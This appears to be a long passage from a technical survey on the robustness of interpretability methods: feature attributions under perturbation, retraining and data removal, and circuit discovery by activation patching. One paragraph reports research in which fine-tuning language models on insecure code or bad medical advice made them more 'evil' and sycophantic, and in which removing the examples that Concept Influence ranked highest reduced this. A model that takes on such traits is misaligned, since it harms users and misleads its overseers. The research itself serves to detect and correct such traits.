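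All these tests of directions use random changes to the data. Apparently no published study has applied the worst-case search to a probing finding about a language model. The closest is Yang and colleagues' work on text classifiers, which concerns single predictions rather than claims about layers or directions.

In the invented example with m = 3 and 1,000 examples per class, removing the worst 1% of each class changes the cosine between the class-mean difference and a fixed, unrelated direction by less than 0.01. A finding that two such directions have a cosine of 0.26 should therefore survive, though real activations with extreme values could be more vulnerable. Fragile findings are probably more common for probes trained with little or no penalty, because a few examples near the boundary may determine the probe's direction.

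## Feature attributions under small changes to the explained input

To test a feature attribution, an analyst changes the explained input slightly, recomputes the scores and sees how far they move, since that input can't be left out. If correcting a typo in a film review leaves a sentiment model's output at 0.70 but moves the highest score from "not" to "film", a reader will doubt the attribution, although the scores may have moved for a good reason.

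### Measuring local sensitivity

Let a(x) be the vector of attribution scores for input x, with one score per feature. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, define max-sensitivity as the largest change in the scores within a small radius r of the input:

$$S(x,r) = \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le r}\lVert a(x')-a(x)\rVert.$$

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, instead divide the change in the scores by the change in the input:

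$$R(x,r) = \max_{\lVert x'-x\rVert\le r}\frac{\lVert a(x')-a(x)\rVert}{\lVert x'-x\rVert}.$$

Max-sensitivity is at most r times this ratio. If the scores jump somewhere in the neighbourhood, the ratio can grow without limit, because inputs on either side of the jump can be arbitrarily close together. Max-sensitivity, however, stays finite as long as the scores do.

The sensitivity of the prediction is instead the largest change in the output f(x) over the same neighbourhood. For f(x) = 100x₁, changing x₁ by 0.01 changes the output by 1, but the gradient, a common attribution, stays at 100. The opposite case, where the attribution scores change but the output doesn't, is more worrying.

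Analysts cannot try every input in a neighbourhood, so they sample or search, and the value they report is a lower bound on the true maximum. Both measures grow with the size of the scores, so comparing two methods requires putting their scores on a common scale. A low value does not prove that a method is good because, as Yeh and colleagues point out, a method that gives the same scores for every input has a sensitivity of zero.

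### Kinks and curvature

For the function f(x) = max(x₁, x₂), gradient scores can jump while the output stays the same. The gradient is (1, 0) at (1.00, 0.99), where only x₁ affects the maximum, and (0, 1) at (0.99, 1.00). The output is 1.00 at both points, which are only 0.014 apart, yet the whole attribution moves from one feature to the other. The change in the scores has length 1.41, 100 times the change in the input. For (1.0000, 0.9999) and (0.9999, 1.0000), the ratio is 10,000.

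The cause is the kink along the line x₁ = x₂, where the slope changes abruptly. Many image networks consist largely of ReLUs, units that pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, and every ReLU adds a kink.

Strong curvature in a smooth function has nearly the same effect. For a small change δ in the input, the gradient changes by about Cδ, where C is the matrix of second derivatives of the output with respect to the input. A smooth version of the maximum is τ log(exp(x₁/τ) + exp(x₂/τ)), whose gradient with respect to x₁ is σ((x₁ − x₂)/τ). With τ = 0.1, changing x₁ − x₂ from 0.01 to −0.01 changes the gradient scores from (0.525, 0.475) to (0.475, 0.525). With τ = 0.001, the curvature near the line x₁ = x₂ is 100 times stronger, and the same change moves the scores from (1, 0) to (0, 1), to three decimals.

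### Early tests on images and tables

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, searched for changes to a photograph that rearrange its attribution but not its predicted label. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a small image network, classified correctly, and three attribution methods:

- the plain gradient;
- integrated gradients, which average the gradient along the straight line from a reference image to the explained one and multiply it by the difference between the two;
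- DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference image and passes the differences back through the layers.

The attack altered the image in 300 small steps, each chosen to lower the scores of the most important pixels or to shift the centre of the attribution map. It kept the change to every pixel value within a fixed limit. Because the second derivatives of a ReLU network are zero almost everywhere, Ghorbani and colleagues computed the steps on a smoothed copy of the network, then ran the original network on the altered images.

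When random noise raised or lowered each pixel value by 8, on average less than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 for each of the three methods. Deliberate attacks changed the attributions far more, though integrated gradients were the least affected. In one photograph of a lorry, an attack moved the focus of the attribution map to a cloud above the lorry.

Random noise changes the maps less than the figure for it suggests, because pixels with nearly equal scores can easily swap places at the cut-off of any top-k list. In their appendix, Ghorbani and colleagues note that the noise hardly changed the overall shape of the maps.

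They also attacked influence scores by altering the test image whose prediction the scores were meant to explain. They had trained the network's last layer on 1,000 photographs to distinguish roses from sunflowers. When they changed each pixel value by at most 8, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five on average.

Their explanation is based partly on the number of dimensions. If the output is g(w'x), a change δ alters each gradient score by the relative amount w'δ · g''/g'. An attacker who moves every feature by ε in the direction of its weight's sign makes w'δ equal to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. With 150,000 equal weights and a weight vector of length one, that is about 387ε, compared with roughly ε for random signs. This explains why coordinated changes are much more effective than noise. But the relative change is the same for every feature,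 so this one-unit model can't reorder the scores. Reordering them takes at least two units with different weights, as in the maximum.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola searched within 0.1 of each input for the change that maximised the ratio R. In one example, a network assigned a probability of 0.7308 to a photograph of a bull mastiff and 0.7307 to an altered copy, yet the two gradient maps looked remarkably different. On handwritten digits, small changes significantly affected all the methods they tried. The most affected was LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's outputs on random variations of the input. They concluded that methods that query the model on altered inputs, as LIME does, are less stable than methods based on gradients.

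Some of that instability comes from randomness in the attribution method rather than from the change in the input. As Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) explain in *When Can You Trust Your Explanations?*, LIME draws new random variations every time it runs, so its scores differ between two runs on the same input. Dividing that random difference by a tiny distance between inputs gives a large ratio. Also, in most of the tests on tabular data, the explained model was a random forest, whose own output changes in jumps.

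### Bounds for methods that remove features

*On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) derives upper bounds on how much attribution scores can change when the input changes slightly. The bounds apply to methods that remove sets of features, record the model's predictions and combine them into scores. Examples include occlusion, which removes one feature at a time, and Shapley values, which average the effect of adding a feature over all possible sets of the others.

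The derivation assumes that moving the input by a distance t changes the output by at most Lt, for some constant L. It then has three steps:

1. Removing features means replacing them. If the replacements are fixed baseline values, or random values drawn without regard to the remaining features (marginal removal), they are the same for both inputs. The prediction with any set removed therefore also changes by at most Lt.
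2. Each Shapley score is a weighted average of differences between two such predictions, so it changes by at most 2Lt.
3. With d features, the vector of scores changes by at most √d times as much:

$$\lVert a(x')-a(x)\rVert \le 2\sqrt d\,L\,\lVert x'-x\rVert.$$

The same bound holds for occlusion.

Conditional removal draws the replacements from the values that are plausible given the remaining features. A small change in the remaining features then shifts the replacements too, and L in the bound becomes L + 2BM. Here B is the largest possible size of the output, which is 1 for a probability, and M limits how quickly the distribution of replacements can change. For two standardised, normally distributed features with correlation ρ, the formula that Lin and colleagues give works out as

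$$M = \tfrac12\sqrt{\frac{2\rho}{1-\rho^2}}.$$

This is 0 for independent features, 0.58 for a correlation of 0.5 and 5.0 for 0.99, so a correlation of 0.99 adds about 10 to L. With perfect correlation the bound is infinite. In their simulation of that case, the scores changed by a finite amount, but more than under baseline or marginal removal. Conditional removal does have the advantage of giving the same scores to two models that agree on all realistic inputs.

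For the maximum, L is 1 and d is 2, so the bound on the change in the scores is 0.04. The table compares five methods on the two points, with (0, 0) as the baseline for methods that need one.

| Method | Scores at (1.00, 0.99) | Scores at (0.99, 1.00) | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 |
| Integrated gradients | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1.41 |
| Gradient averaged over noise with standard deviation 0.1 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.47, 0.53) | 0.08 |
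| Occlusion | (0.01, 0) | (0, 0.01) | 0.014 |
| Shapley values | (0.505, 0.495) | (0.495, 0.505) | 0.014 |

Integrated gradients jump as well, because the whole line from (0, 0) to either point lies on one side of the kink. Occlusion is as stable as Shapley values but gives both features almost no attribution, because the maximum barely changes when only one is removed. Occlusion and Shapley values are stable here because they only require a limit on how fast the output changes. Gradient methods require a limit on how fast the gradient changes, and the maximum function has no such limit.

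This advantage doesn't contradict the low stability of LIME in the earlier tests, because the bounds assume exact calculation, without sampling noise. They are also very loose for real networks, since L has to hold for every possible input. In practice, they are mainly useful for suggesting what to change in the model. Weight decay tends to lower L, and Lin and colleagues found that networks trained with more of it had more stable Shapley scores on four data sets, one about wine and three of images. But strong weight decay could also reduce accuracy on the largest images.

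### When a jumping attribution is right

The gradient of max(x₁, x₂) is correct at both (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00). At the first point, raising x₁ by 0.005 raises the output by 0.005, while raising x₂ by 0.005 does nothing. At the second point, the effects are reversed. Ghorbani and colleagues concede that in their own attacks, too, the gradient map accurately describes the network at both the original and the altered image, and that the fragility is in the network. An unstable attribution therefore does not by itself show that the attribution method is at fault.

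Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think that how stable an explanation should be depends on its purpose. Suppose an image classifier relies partly on background noise that matters in one photograph and not in the next. An engineer debugging the classifier needs to see those pixels. Someone who wants to learn about the objects in the photographs needs the features that matter consistently, so they argue that the explanation may have to be more stable than the model. This is reasonable, but the analyst should then present the explanation as a description of the model's behaviour over a neighbourhood of the input.

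To check whether extra stability costs accuracy, Yeh and colleagues use a measure called infidelity. It is the average squared difference between the change in output that the scores predict and the real one, over a chosen distribution of changes δ:

$$\text{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_\delta\Big[\big(\delta'a(x) - [f(x)-f(x-\delta)]\big)^2\Big].$$

They then smoothed attributions with SmoothGrad, which averages the scores over noisy copies of the input. For gradients on handwritten digits, max-sensitivity fell from 0.86 to 0.23 and infidelity from 4.12 to 1.84. For gradients multiplied by the input on ImageNet, max-sensitivity fell from 1.16 to 0.59, while infidelity barely changed, from 0.25 to 0.24. Moderate smoothing therefore made the scores more stable without reducing their fidelity.

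Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, report the opposite. SmoothGrad was among the most stable methods they tested but had the lowest fidelity. They measured fidelity by setting random groups of pixels to a baseline and correlating the groups' summed scores with the drop in output. Part of the gap may come from comparing two different kinds of score. Integrated gradients, which did well, includes the difference between input and baseline, whereas SmoothGrad as usually applied gives raw slopes. Yeh and colleagues warn against comparing the two directly.

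*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains the conflict better, as a tension between fidelity at the exact input and fidelity averaged over its neighbourhood. The results for the maximum function at (1.00, 0.99) support this explanation. For random changes with a standard deviation of 0.1 per feature, the smoothed scores have about half the infidelity of the gradient (0.0045 against 0.0089). For changes of 0.001, the gradient is practically exact, while both smoothed scores are off by 0.47. An analyst who reports fidelity should therefore also report the size of the changes.

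### Separating the method from the model

The simplest control is to run the method twice on the same input. Any difference between the runs is noise from the method, so only larger changes when the input is perturbed need another explanation. A second control is to explain a linear model, whose gradient is the same at every input. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola found that LIME and SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, were stable on a linear classifier but not on a small neural network. This suggests that the network's nonlinearity caused much of the instability.

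The most direct control is to change the features with high scores by a stated amount, first in the original input and then in the altered one, and check whether the output responds as the scores predict. If the predictions hold for both inputs, the model behaves differently on the two. If they fail for either input, the attribution method is at fault, at least for changes of that size.

Many evaluations instead require the prediction to stay the same, which is a weaker check. A fixed label is not enough, because the network's confidence may still change a lot, so Kiourti and colleagues compare inputs only if the logit, the network's raw score for the predicted class, is also similar. For each image, they trained a separate generator to produce such inputs. They tested their measure on a well-trained and a badly trained network for each of three image data sets. On the data set of small colour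 photographs, an older sensitivity measure ranked integrated gradients as the least stable method for the well-trained network but the fourth most stable for the badly trained one. Their own measure ranked the methods in the same order for both networks.

That consistency is weaker evidence than it looks. The measure uses raw distances between scores, so a method whose scores are always small will rank as stable on any network. The logit was also allowed to differ by up to 5, which multiplies the odds of the class by about 148 if the other logits stay fixed. Even identical outputs don't show that the network works the same way on both inputs, as the two points of the maximum show.

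Some recent work requires a good explanation to be stable. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) lists stability under small, non-adversarial changes as the first of four axioms. The gradient of the maximum fails this axiom even though it is right at both points, so adopting the axiom assumes an answer to the dispute. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (2025) instead uses "stability" to mean the share of small perturbations that preserve the model's prediction, which can be high even when the attribution scores change a lot.

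The choice of perturbation also matters, because random noise can produce inputs unlike anything in the training set, where the network's behaviour is largely arbitrary. In one example from Kiourti and colleagues, adding uniform noise of at most 0.05 to each pixel value changed the predicted class in about half of the noisy copies, and noise of at most 0.06 changed it in 85%. A kink also matters less if real inputs never come near it.

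Vascotto and colleagues kept their perturbations close to real data. They grouped the validation data into clusters of about ten and represented each cluster by a typical member. To perturb an input, they moved its numerical features part of the way (5% by default) towards the typical member of a nearby cluster, and occasionally copied a categorical feature from it. They made 100 altered copies of each input, discarded those with a different predicted class, and averaged the rank correlations between the original and new attribution scores. On average, attributions were more stable under these perturbations than under random noise. But they did not match the two kinds of perturbation for distance, so the size of the changes may explain some of the difference.

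The share of stable attributions varied widely between data sets. Attributions counted as stable if their average correlation met a threshold of 0.80 and similar inputs also had stable scores. For a combination of three attribution methods, the share was 79% for ocean data, 63% for census data on income and 7.5% for white wine. It was zero for mushrooms, although all three networks trained on that data set classified every training example correctly. All the mushroom features are categorical, so even the smallest change replaces a whole value, such as one colour with another.

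One test of whether low stability indicates a region where models are unreliable compared the predictions of three networks with similar accuracy. On credit data, the networks disagreed on 44% of the inputs with unstable attributions and 18% of those with stable ones. On census data, the figures were 19% and 6%. On bean data, they were 4.4% and 4.7%, so unstable attributions did not indicate more disagreement there.

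## Training and reference inputs behind a feature attribution

An attribution can also change while the explained input stays the same. The scores depend on the training set through the network's parameters, and many methods also compare the explained input with a reference set.

### The influence of a training input

Let a(θ, x) be the vector of attribution scores for the explained input x in a network with parameters θ. With x fixed, the weight of training input i affects the scores only by changing the fitted parameters. The chain rule therefore gives

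$$\frac{\partial a}{\partial w_i} = \frac{\partial a}{\partial\theta}\,\frac{\partial\hat\theta}{\partial w_i} = -\frac{\partial a}{\partial\theta}\,H^{-1}\nabla\ell_i,$$

and the predicted effect of removing the input is the negative of this. If the finding is that "not" matters more than "film", the analyst can use the gap between the two scores as the quantity of interest.

For gradient attributions, a is the derivative of the output f with respect to the input x, so ∂a/∂θ consists of the mixed derivatives ∂²f/∂θ∂x, which describe how each feature's slope changes with each parameter. With 1,000 features and a million parameters, there are a billion of these derivatives, but an analyst studying one score, or the gap between two, only needs to differentiate that one number with respect to θ, which takes one more backward pass.

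A network with a single ReLU, f(x) = v·max(0, ux), illustrates the mixed derivatives. Where ux is positive, the slope in x is uv, so its derivative is u with respect to v and v with respect to u. The second derivative in x alone is zero there. If removing a training input makes ux negative, the slope jumps to zero, which the formula can't predict. The formula also has the weaknesses of Hessian-based scores in deep networks.

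A training input can have no influence on a prediction but still determine its attribution. In a hypothetical example, an analyst uses least squares to fit a linear model with two features and no intercept to 100 inputs. Ninety-eight inputs are at (1, 1) with label 2 or at (−1, −1) with label −2. The other two are at (1, −1), with labels 1 and −3. The fitted coefficients, which are also the gradient attributions, are 0.5 and 1.5, so the second feature appears more important. If the analyst refits the model without the input labelled −3, the coefficients become 1.5 and 0.5, and the first feature appears more important. Both models predict 2 for an input at (1, 1).

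The two features are equal in almost all the data, so the data determine the sum of the coefficients well and their difference poorly. The curvature of the loss is 196 in the direction that changes the sum and only 4 in the direction that changes the difference, so multiplying by H⁻¹ enlarges changes in the difference relative to changes in the sum. The removed input has an influence score of 0 for the prediction and −1 for the difference (first coefficient minus second). By this score, removing the input should raise the difference from −1 to 0, but it actually raises it to 1 because the input has a leverage of 0.5.

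If the last layer is a ridge regression and the earlier layers are frozen, an analyst can compute exactly how deleting training examples changes an attribution. Gradients, integrated gradients and Shapley values of the raw output are all linear in the last layer's coefficients, and an exact formula gives those coefficients after the deletion, so the new attribution follows directly from them.

In *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) use a similar linearity for decision trees and random forests rather than neural networks. They keep every split in a tree fixed and suppose that a few extra training examples with unknown labels fall into its leaves. If 20 of the 60 examples in a leaf belong to the target class, one extra example puts the leaf's value between 20/61 and 21/61. Shapley values are linear in the leaf values, so the researchers can bound each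 Shapley value over every way of distributing the extra examples. Retraining could also move the splits, just as it could change a network's earlier layers, but neither calculation accounts for these changes.

### Finding the training data behind an explanation

One can also search for influential training inputs without a Hessian. Artelt and Hammer (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Training Samples on Explanations*, call a set of training samples influential if removing it significantly changes an explanation, averaged over the randomness of training. They tested their method on counterfactual explanations instead of feature attributions. For a rejected loan application, a counterfactual explanation is a change to the applicant's data that would have led to acceptance. The size of that change is called the cost of recourse.

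Artelt and Hammer's algorithm trains the model on one example at a time, recomputes the explanation after each step and attributes the change to the example just used. An example's score is the average change attributed to it over many passes and random initialisations. To save computation, they replaced the cost of recourse during this procedure with the gap between the network's two logits. Unlike unrolled differentiation, the method counts only the immediate effect of each step, even if later steps enlarge or undo it.

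The models were neural networks with two hidden layers, trained on data about 442 diabetes patients or 1,000 German credit applicants. Artelt and Hammer removed between 1% and 30% of the training samples, starting with those that had the highest scores, and retrained. The average cost of recourse fell in almost all cases, but it often rose when they instead removed the samples that contributed most to predictive performance. Searching for the samples that most affect performance can therefore miss samples that affect an explanation.

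However, the average covers only people whom the model rejects. Retraining may change whom it rejects, so a lower average doesn't necessarily mean a lower cost for the same people. The algorithm also scores samples one at a time and gives no guarantee about removing several together, so masking is possible here too.

### From a concept direction to training data

In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) replace the attribution with a concept direction. They fix a vector v in activation space and use the activation along it, φ(θ) = v'h(x; θ), as the quantity of interest for a test input x. Their method, also called Concept Influence, ranks training examples by how much they raise or lower that activation.

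Kowal and colleagues tested Concept Influence on two open-weight language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They fine-tuned both on four data sets in which half of the answers were sound and half were faulty, for example insecure code or bad medical advice. Training on such faulty answers can make a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They ranked the training examples using directions for "evil" and for sycophancy, removed the highest-ranked ones, retrained the models and had another language model rate the answers. Removing these examples substantially reduced both traits, and Concept Influence did better than ordinary influence functions, which use the loss on the test answer.

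The choice of quantity made a large difference. The two methods' scores had a correlation of only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four data sets, although both methods used the EK-FAC approximation to the Hessian. In the opposite test, Kowal and colleagues trained only on the highest-ranked examples. For insecure code, the "evil" rating was about 1 out of 100 after training on the whole data set and about ten times as high after training on only these examples.

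They also tried a much simpler filter, which projects each training example's activations onto v. Scoring 1,000 examples took 57 seconds, compared with 1,170 seconds for Concept Influence, not counting the time to compute the inverse Hessian. The filter often worked well, but on data with mathematical mistakes it sometimes failed to identify the harmful examples at all.

These experiments don't test whether v is a stable direction for the concept. If an analyst estimates v by running concept examples through the network, then changing the training set changes v as well. The full derivative with respect to the weight of a training input is

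$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\big(v'h(x)\big) = v'\,\frac{\partial h(x)}{\partial w_i} + h(x)'\,\frac{\partial v}{\partial w_i}.$$

Concept Influence computes only the first term, because it holds v fixed. In the tests of concept directions described earlier, the analyst changes the concept examples, which changes v while the network and h(x) stay fixed.

A high score means that the document raised the activation along the particular vector v, but the document may not have strengthened the concept. Suppose that without the document, the network would represent the concept just as strongly, but in a direction 60 degrees from v. The activation along v would then fall by half, although refitting v on the network trained without the document would show no loss. Kowal and colleagues' retraining tests provide some evidence that v also tracks the behaviour, since the ratings came from a separate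 model.

### One odd value in the reference set

For Shapley values with marginal removal, which Zhu and colleagues also use, the value of a set of features is the average prediction when all other features take their values from the reference set. In a linear model with coefficients β_j, adding feature j to any set replaces its reference mean r̄_j with its explained value x_j. The prediction always changes by the same amount, so the attribution is

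$$a_j = \beta_j\,(x_j - \bar r_j).$$

Suppose the coefficient is 1 and the explained value is 1. Of 100 reference values, 99 are 0.5 and one is 100.5. Their mean is 1.5, so the attribution is 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and the feature appears to lower the prediction. Without the 100.5, the mean is 0.5 and the attribution is +0.5. Removing one reference input therefore changes the sign, even though the model and the explained input stay the same.

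Both scores are correct, since the explained value is below the first mean and above the second. If the odd value is a data-entry error, the analyst should remove it and report the second score. If it is genuine, the negative score is still a poor summary, because the explained value is higher than 99 of the 100 reference values. A median or a stated typical input may be a better reference.

This sensitivity is easy to test exactly, even for a nonlinear network. The value of every set of features is an average over the reference inputs, and Shapley values are linear in these values, so the attribution is the average of the n attributions computed with each reference input alone. The effect of removing a reference input therefore follows from the formula for removing a value from a mean. Sorting the single-reference attributions shows which set of any given size would change the result most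 if removed, with no risk of masking. In the example, these attributions are 0.5 for the 99 ordinary values and −99.5 for the odd one. This method doesn't work for conditional removal of features, because the distribution of the replacements has to be estimated again each time a reference input is removed.

The effect of removing one reference input also depends on the scale of the output. A probability lies between 0 and 1, so the attribution computed from each reference input lies between −1 and 1. Removing one of 100 reference inputs can then change the average attribution by at most about 0.02. For raw logits, the change has no such limit because logits are unbounded.

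In the preprint *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) measured ordinary sampling variation from this source in a neural network trained on breast cancer data with 30 features. They kept the network fixed and ran KernelSHAP, which approximates Shapley values, 20 times with different random reference samples. They call a pair of features unstable if its order in the importance ranking flips more than 10% of the time. Of the 435 pairs, 47 (11%) were unstable with 50 reference inputs and 18 (4%) with 200. Redrawing a random sample is a milder test than removing the most influential reference input, so these figures don't rule out the problem in the example.

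### Global rankings and the inputs behind them

To rank features for a model as a whole, analysts often average the absolute attribution of each feature over many explained inputs. In a global ranking, the explained inputs are a data set like any other, so the analyst can leave some of them out. With m explained inputs, the gap between features A and B is

$$G_A - G_B = \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m d_i, \qquad d_i = |a_A(x_i)| - |a_B(x_i)|.$$

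This is again a mean. If A leads, the analyst can find the smallest number of inputs whose removal ends that lead by sorting the d_i from largest to smallest and removing inputs from the top until the remaining sum is no longer positive. This number is exact as long as the model and the reference set stay fixed.

In an invented example with 1,000 explained inputs, feature B always has an absolute attribution of 0.2. Feature A has 0.1 on 995 inputs and 30 on the other five. The averages are about 0.25 for A and 0.20 for B, so A ranks first, even though B has the higher score on 99.5% of the inputs. The differences d_i (A minus B) are 29.8 on each of the five inputs and −0.1 on each of the others, for a sum of 49.5. Removing one of the five lowers the sum to 19.7, and removing two lowers it to −10.1, which reverses the ranking. B also ranks first in about 26% of bootstrap resamples of the explained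 inputs, so an ordinary sampling check would also cast doubt on the ranking.

Ranking A first may be appropriate in a search for rare risks, because A matters enormously for five patients, though hardly at all for the rest. But "the model relies mostly on A" is misleading about the other 995. Reporting the share of inputs on which A outranks B, here 0.5%, alongside the averages would make this clear.

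In *RoSHAP*, Xiang, Shi and colleagues (2026) proved that a feature's summed absolute attribution is approximately normally distributed if no small group of inputs dominates its variance. They found that a small number of observations can dominate it in leukaemia data with 72 samples and 7,129 gene measurements, so they estimated the distributions there without assuming normality.

### When the model is retrained

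Retraining a model on the same data can change its attributions even if its predictions hardly change. In *On the Lack of Robust Interpretability of Neural Text Classifiers*, Zafar, Donini and colleagues (2021) studied four neural networks (BERT, RoBERTa and a smaller version of each) on four text classification tasks. For each network and task, they trained two models that differed only in the initial values of the layers on top of the pretrained network. They compared the 25% of tokens with the highest attributions in each model, using only texts for which both models predicted the same class.

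Overlap here is the number of tokens in both lists divided by the number in at least one. It averaged 0.68 for plain gradients, 0.65 for KernelSHAP and 0.56 for integrated gradients. An overlap of 0.56 means the two lists share about 72% of their tokens, while two random lists would share 25%. The attributions are therefore far from arbitrary, but the top few words a user reads may change with the initialisation. KernelSHAP samples randomly, so some of its disagreement could also appear between two runs on the same model.

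Zafar and colleagues also compared each trained model with an "untrained" one that kept the encoder, the large pretrained part of the trained model, and had random values only in the layers on top. The two models therefore shared most of their parameters, which helps explain why the overlap for plain gradients was 0.69, as high as between two trained models. For KernelSHAP, which depends only on the outputs, the overlap fell to 0.29.

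Xiang and colleagues varied the training data instead of the initialisation. They drew bootstrap resamples, refitted the model on each and computed Shapley values for the inputs left out of that resample. Most of their models were boosted decision trees, not neural networks. On the leukaemia data, three boosted-tree models fitted to different splits all classified the test samples perfectly, yet their top three genes differed. Such a comparison changes both the training inputs and the explained inputs, so it can't show which of them caused the difference.

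In their one experiment with a neural network, they fitted a vision transformer to 50 resamples of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and explained predictions for the same image. The image showed a ship, and most of the models classified it correctly. The highest attribution score was on the water in one run and on the ship in another. This is a single illustrative image, but keeping it fixed isolates the effect of retraining.

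To rank features, Xiang and colleagues multiply the share of runs in which a feature has any attribution by m²/s, where m is the median of its non-zero attributions and s is their standard deviation. The score is higher for large and stable attributions, but it doesn't separate size from stability. Two features with some attribution in every run both score 4 if one has m = 2 and s = 1 and the other has m = 4 and s = 4. For a stability test, reporting the median and the standard deviation separately is clearer.

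Caraker and colleagues connect instability to collinearity, meaning strong correlation between features. If two features carry nearly the same information, equally accurate models can rely on either one, as in the two-coefficient example. They prove that when such models rank two features in opposite orders, no single ranking can include every feature, agree with each model and stay the same after retraining. The proof applies to any type of model, but how often models disagree in this way has to be measured. The table shows their results for the breast cancer data.

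| Models | Neural networks? | What changed between models | Unstable pairs out of 435 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 XGBoost models (boosted trees) | No | Random seed and the split into training and test data | 162 (37%) |
| 50 XGBoost models | No | Random seed only | 102 (23%) |
| 20 small networks | Yes | Chiefly the random initialisation | 380 (87%) |

Caraker and colleagues attribute the difference between 37% and 23% to changes in the test set, on which they computed the attributions. But every new split also changed the training rows, so the difference combines both effects. In a separate comparison with XGBoost, they trained 50 models on different random 80% subsamples of the rows and removed all other randomness. Changing the rows made 45 pairs unstable, while changing only the seed made 67 unstable. They describe the instability from changing the rows as comparable or greater, but by this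 count it was smaller.

The 87% for neural networks is far above the 11% from redrawing the reference sample for one network, so most of the 87% comes from differences between the trained models. The comparison with trees doesn't show that neural networks are generally less stable, because the attribution method and the number of models also differed.

Correlation alone doesn't make a ranking unstable. Two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 and similar importance changed order in 48% of cases. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, changed order in only 2%. On a data set of consumer loans, none of the correlated pairs was unstable.

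Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions over at least 25 models and reporting a tie when two features remain indistinguishable. With averages over 25 models, the two tumour measurements still changed order in 30% of cases. With averages over 50 models they never did, but the team had trained only 50, so every average used the same models.

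## Component importance scores averaged over prompts

Researchers also rank the parts of a network. They often claim that a small subnetwork, or circuit, performs a task such as making a verb agree with its subject. To find the circuit, they average each part's importance score over many prompts and keep the parts above a cut-off, so a few prompts can determine which parts are included.

### Activation patching and its approximations

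A transformer's components include attention heads, which carry information from one token to another, and MLP blocks, which process each token separately. Activation patching measures how much a component matters for one prompt. In a common test task, indirect object identification (IOI), the prompt might be "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", and the correct next word is "Mary". The analyst also needs a corrupted prompt x', such as the same sentence with three different names. Patching then takes four steps:

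1. Run the network on the original prompt x and record an output Y, such as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".
2. Run it on x' and store the component's activation.
3. Run it on x again, but replace the component's activation with the stored one and let all later components respond.
4. Subtract the first value of Y from the new one.

With a_e for the activation of component e, the score is

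$$S_e(x) = Y\big(x;\,a_e(x')\big) - Y\big(x;\,a_e(x)\big).$$

If Y falls from 3.0 to 1.2, the score is −1.8. Analysts can also patch an edge, the connection from one component to a later one, by changing only what the later component receives. GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, has 32,491 edges. Méloux and colleagues count two runs per edge for each prompt, so 1,000 prompts would take about 65 million runs.

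Edge attribution patching (EAP) avoids most of this work by treating the output as a linear function of each activation:

$$S_e(x) \approx \big(a_e(x') - a_e(x)\big)'\,\nabla_{a_e} Y(x).$$

Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores every edge for a prompt using two forward passes and one backward pass. Its linear approximation fails where the output is nonlinear. Suppose Y = max(0, a), with a = 2 on the original prompt and a = −1 on the corrupted one. Patching changes Y by −2, but EAP predicts −3. If the two values of a are swapped, patching changes Y by +2, but EAP predicts 0.

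EAP-IG, a refinement that uses integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several points between the two prompts. In the first case, the gradient is 1 for two thirds of the way and 0 for the rest, so the estimate is the correct −2. EAP-IG can still be wrong if an activation changes unevenly between the prompts. Suppose that as t goes from 0 to 1, one activation equals t² and adds its square to the output, while another equals t and adds 0.9 times its value. Their real effects have sizes 1 and 0.9, but EAP-IG estimates 0.67 and 0.9, so it ranks them in the wrong order.

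Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, propose CEAP, which weights the gradient at each point by how far the activation moves there. CEAP gives 1 and 0.9 in the example. They prove that it always ranks effects correctly when the output is a sum of separate branches, but real networks meet this condition only approximately.

### How one prompt can change a circuit

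Analysts average each edge's scores over the prompts and keep the edges whose averages are largest in absolute value. They may keep a fixed number, or add edges until the circuit reproduces, say, 80% of the network's behaviour. An invented example with three components, ten prompts and a circuit limited to two components shows how sensitive the result can be to individual prompts.

| Component | Score on each of prompts 1–9 | Score on prompt 10 | Average | Average without prompt 10 |
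|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.20 | 1.40 | 0.32 | 0.20 |

With all ten prompts, the circuit consists of A and C, but without prompt 10 it consists of A and B. These two circuits share one component out of three, so their Jaccard index, the overlap measure that Zafar and colleagues used for lists of tokens, is 1/3.

As with a global ranking of input features, sorting the differences between the stored scores gives the exact number of prompts whose removal would swap B and C. In a real network, one swap can lead to further changes, because selection procedures often remove edges that no longer connect to anything. Averaging can also hide a component completely. If its score is +0.5 on half of the prompts and −0.5 on the other half, its average is zero, even though it matters on every prompt.

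### Variation in scores and in circuits

Méloux and colleagues computed exact scores for every edge of GPT-2 small on IOI and on Greater-Than, a task in which the model completes a span of years with a later year. Across prompts, the standard deviation of an edge's score was often close to half its mean. Because patching gives the exact effect for a given pair of prompts, this variation comes from the edge mattering more on some prompts than on others, not from measurement error.

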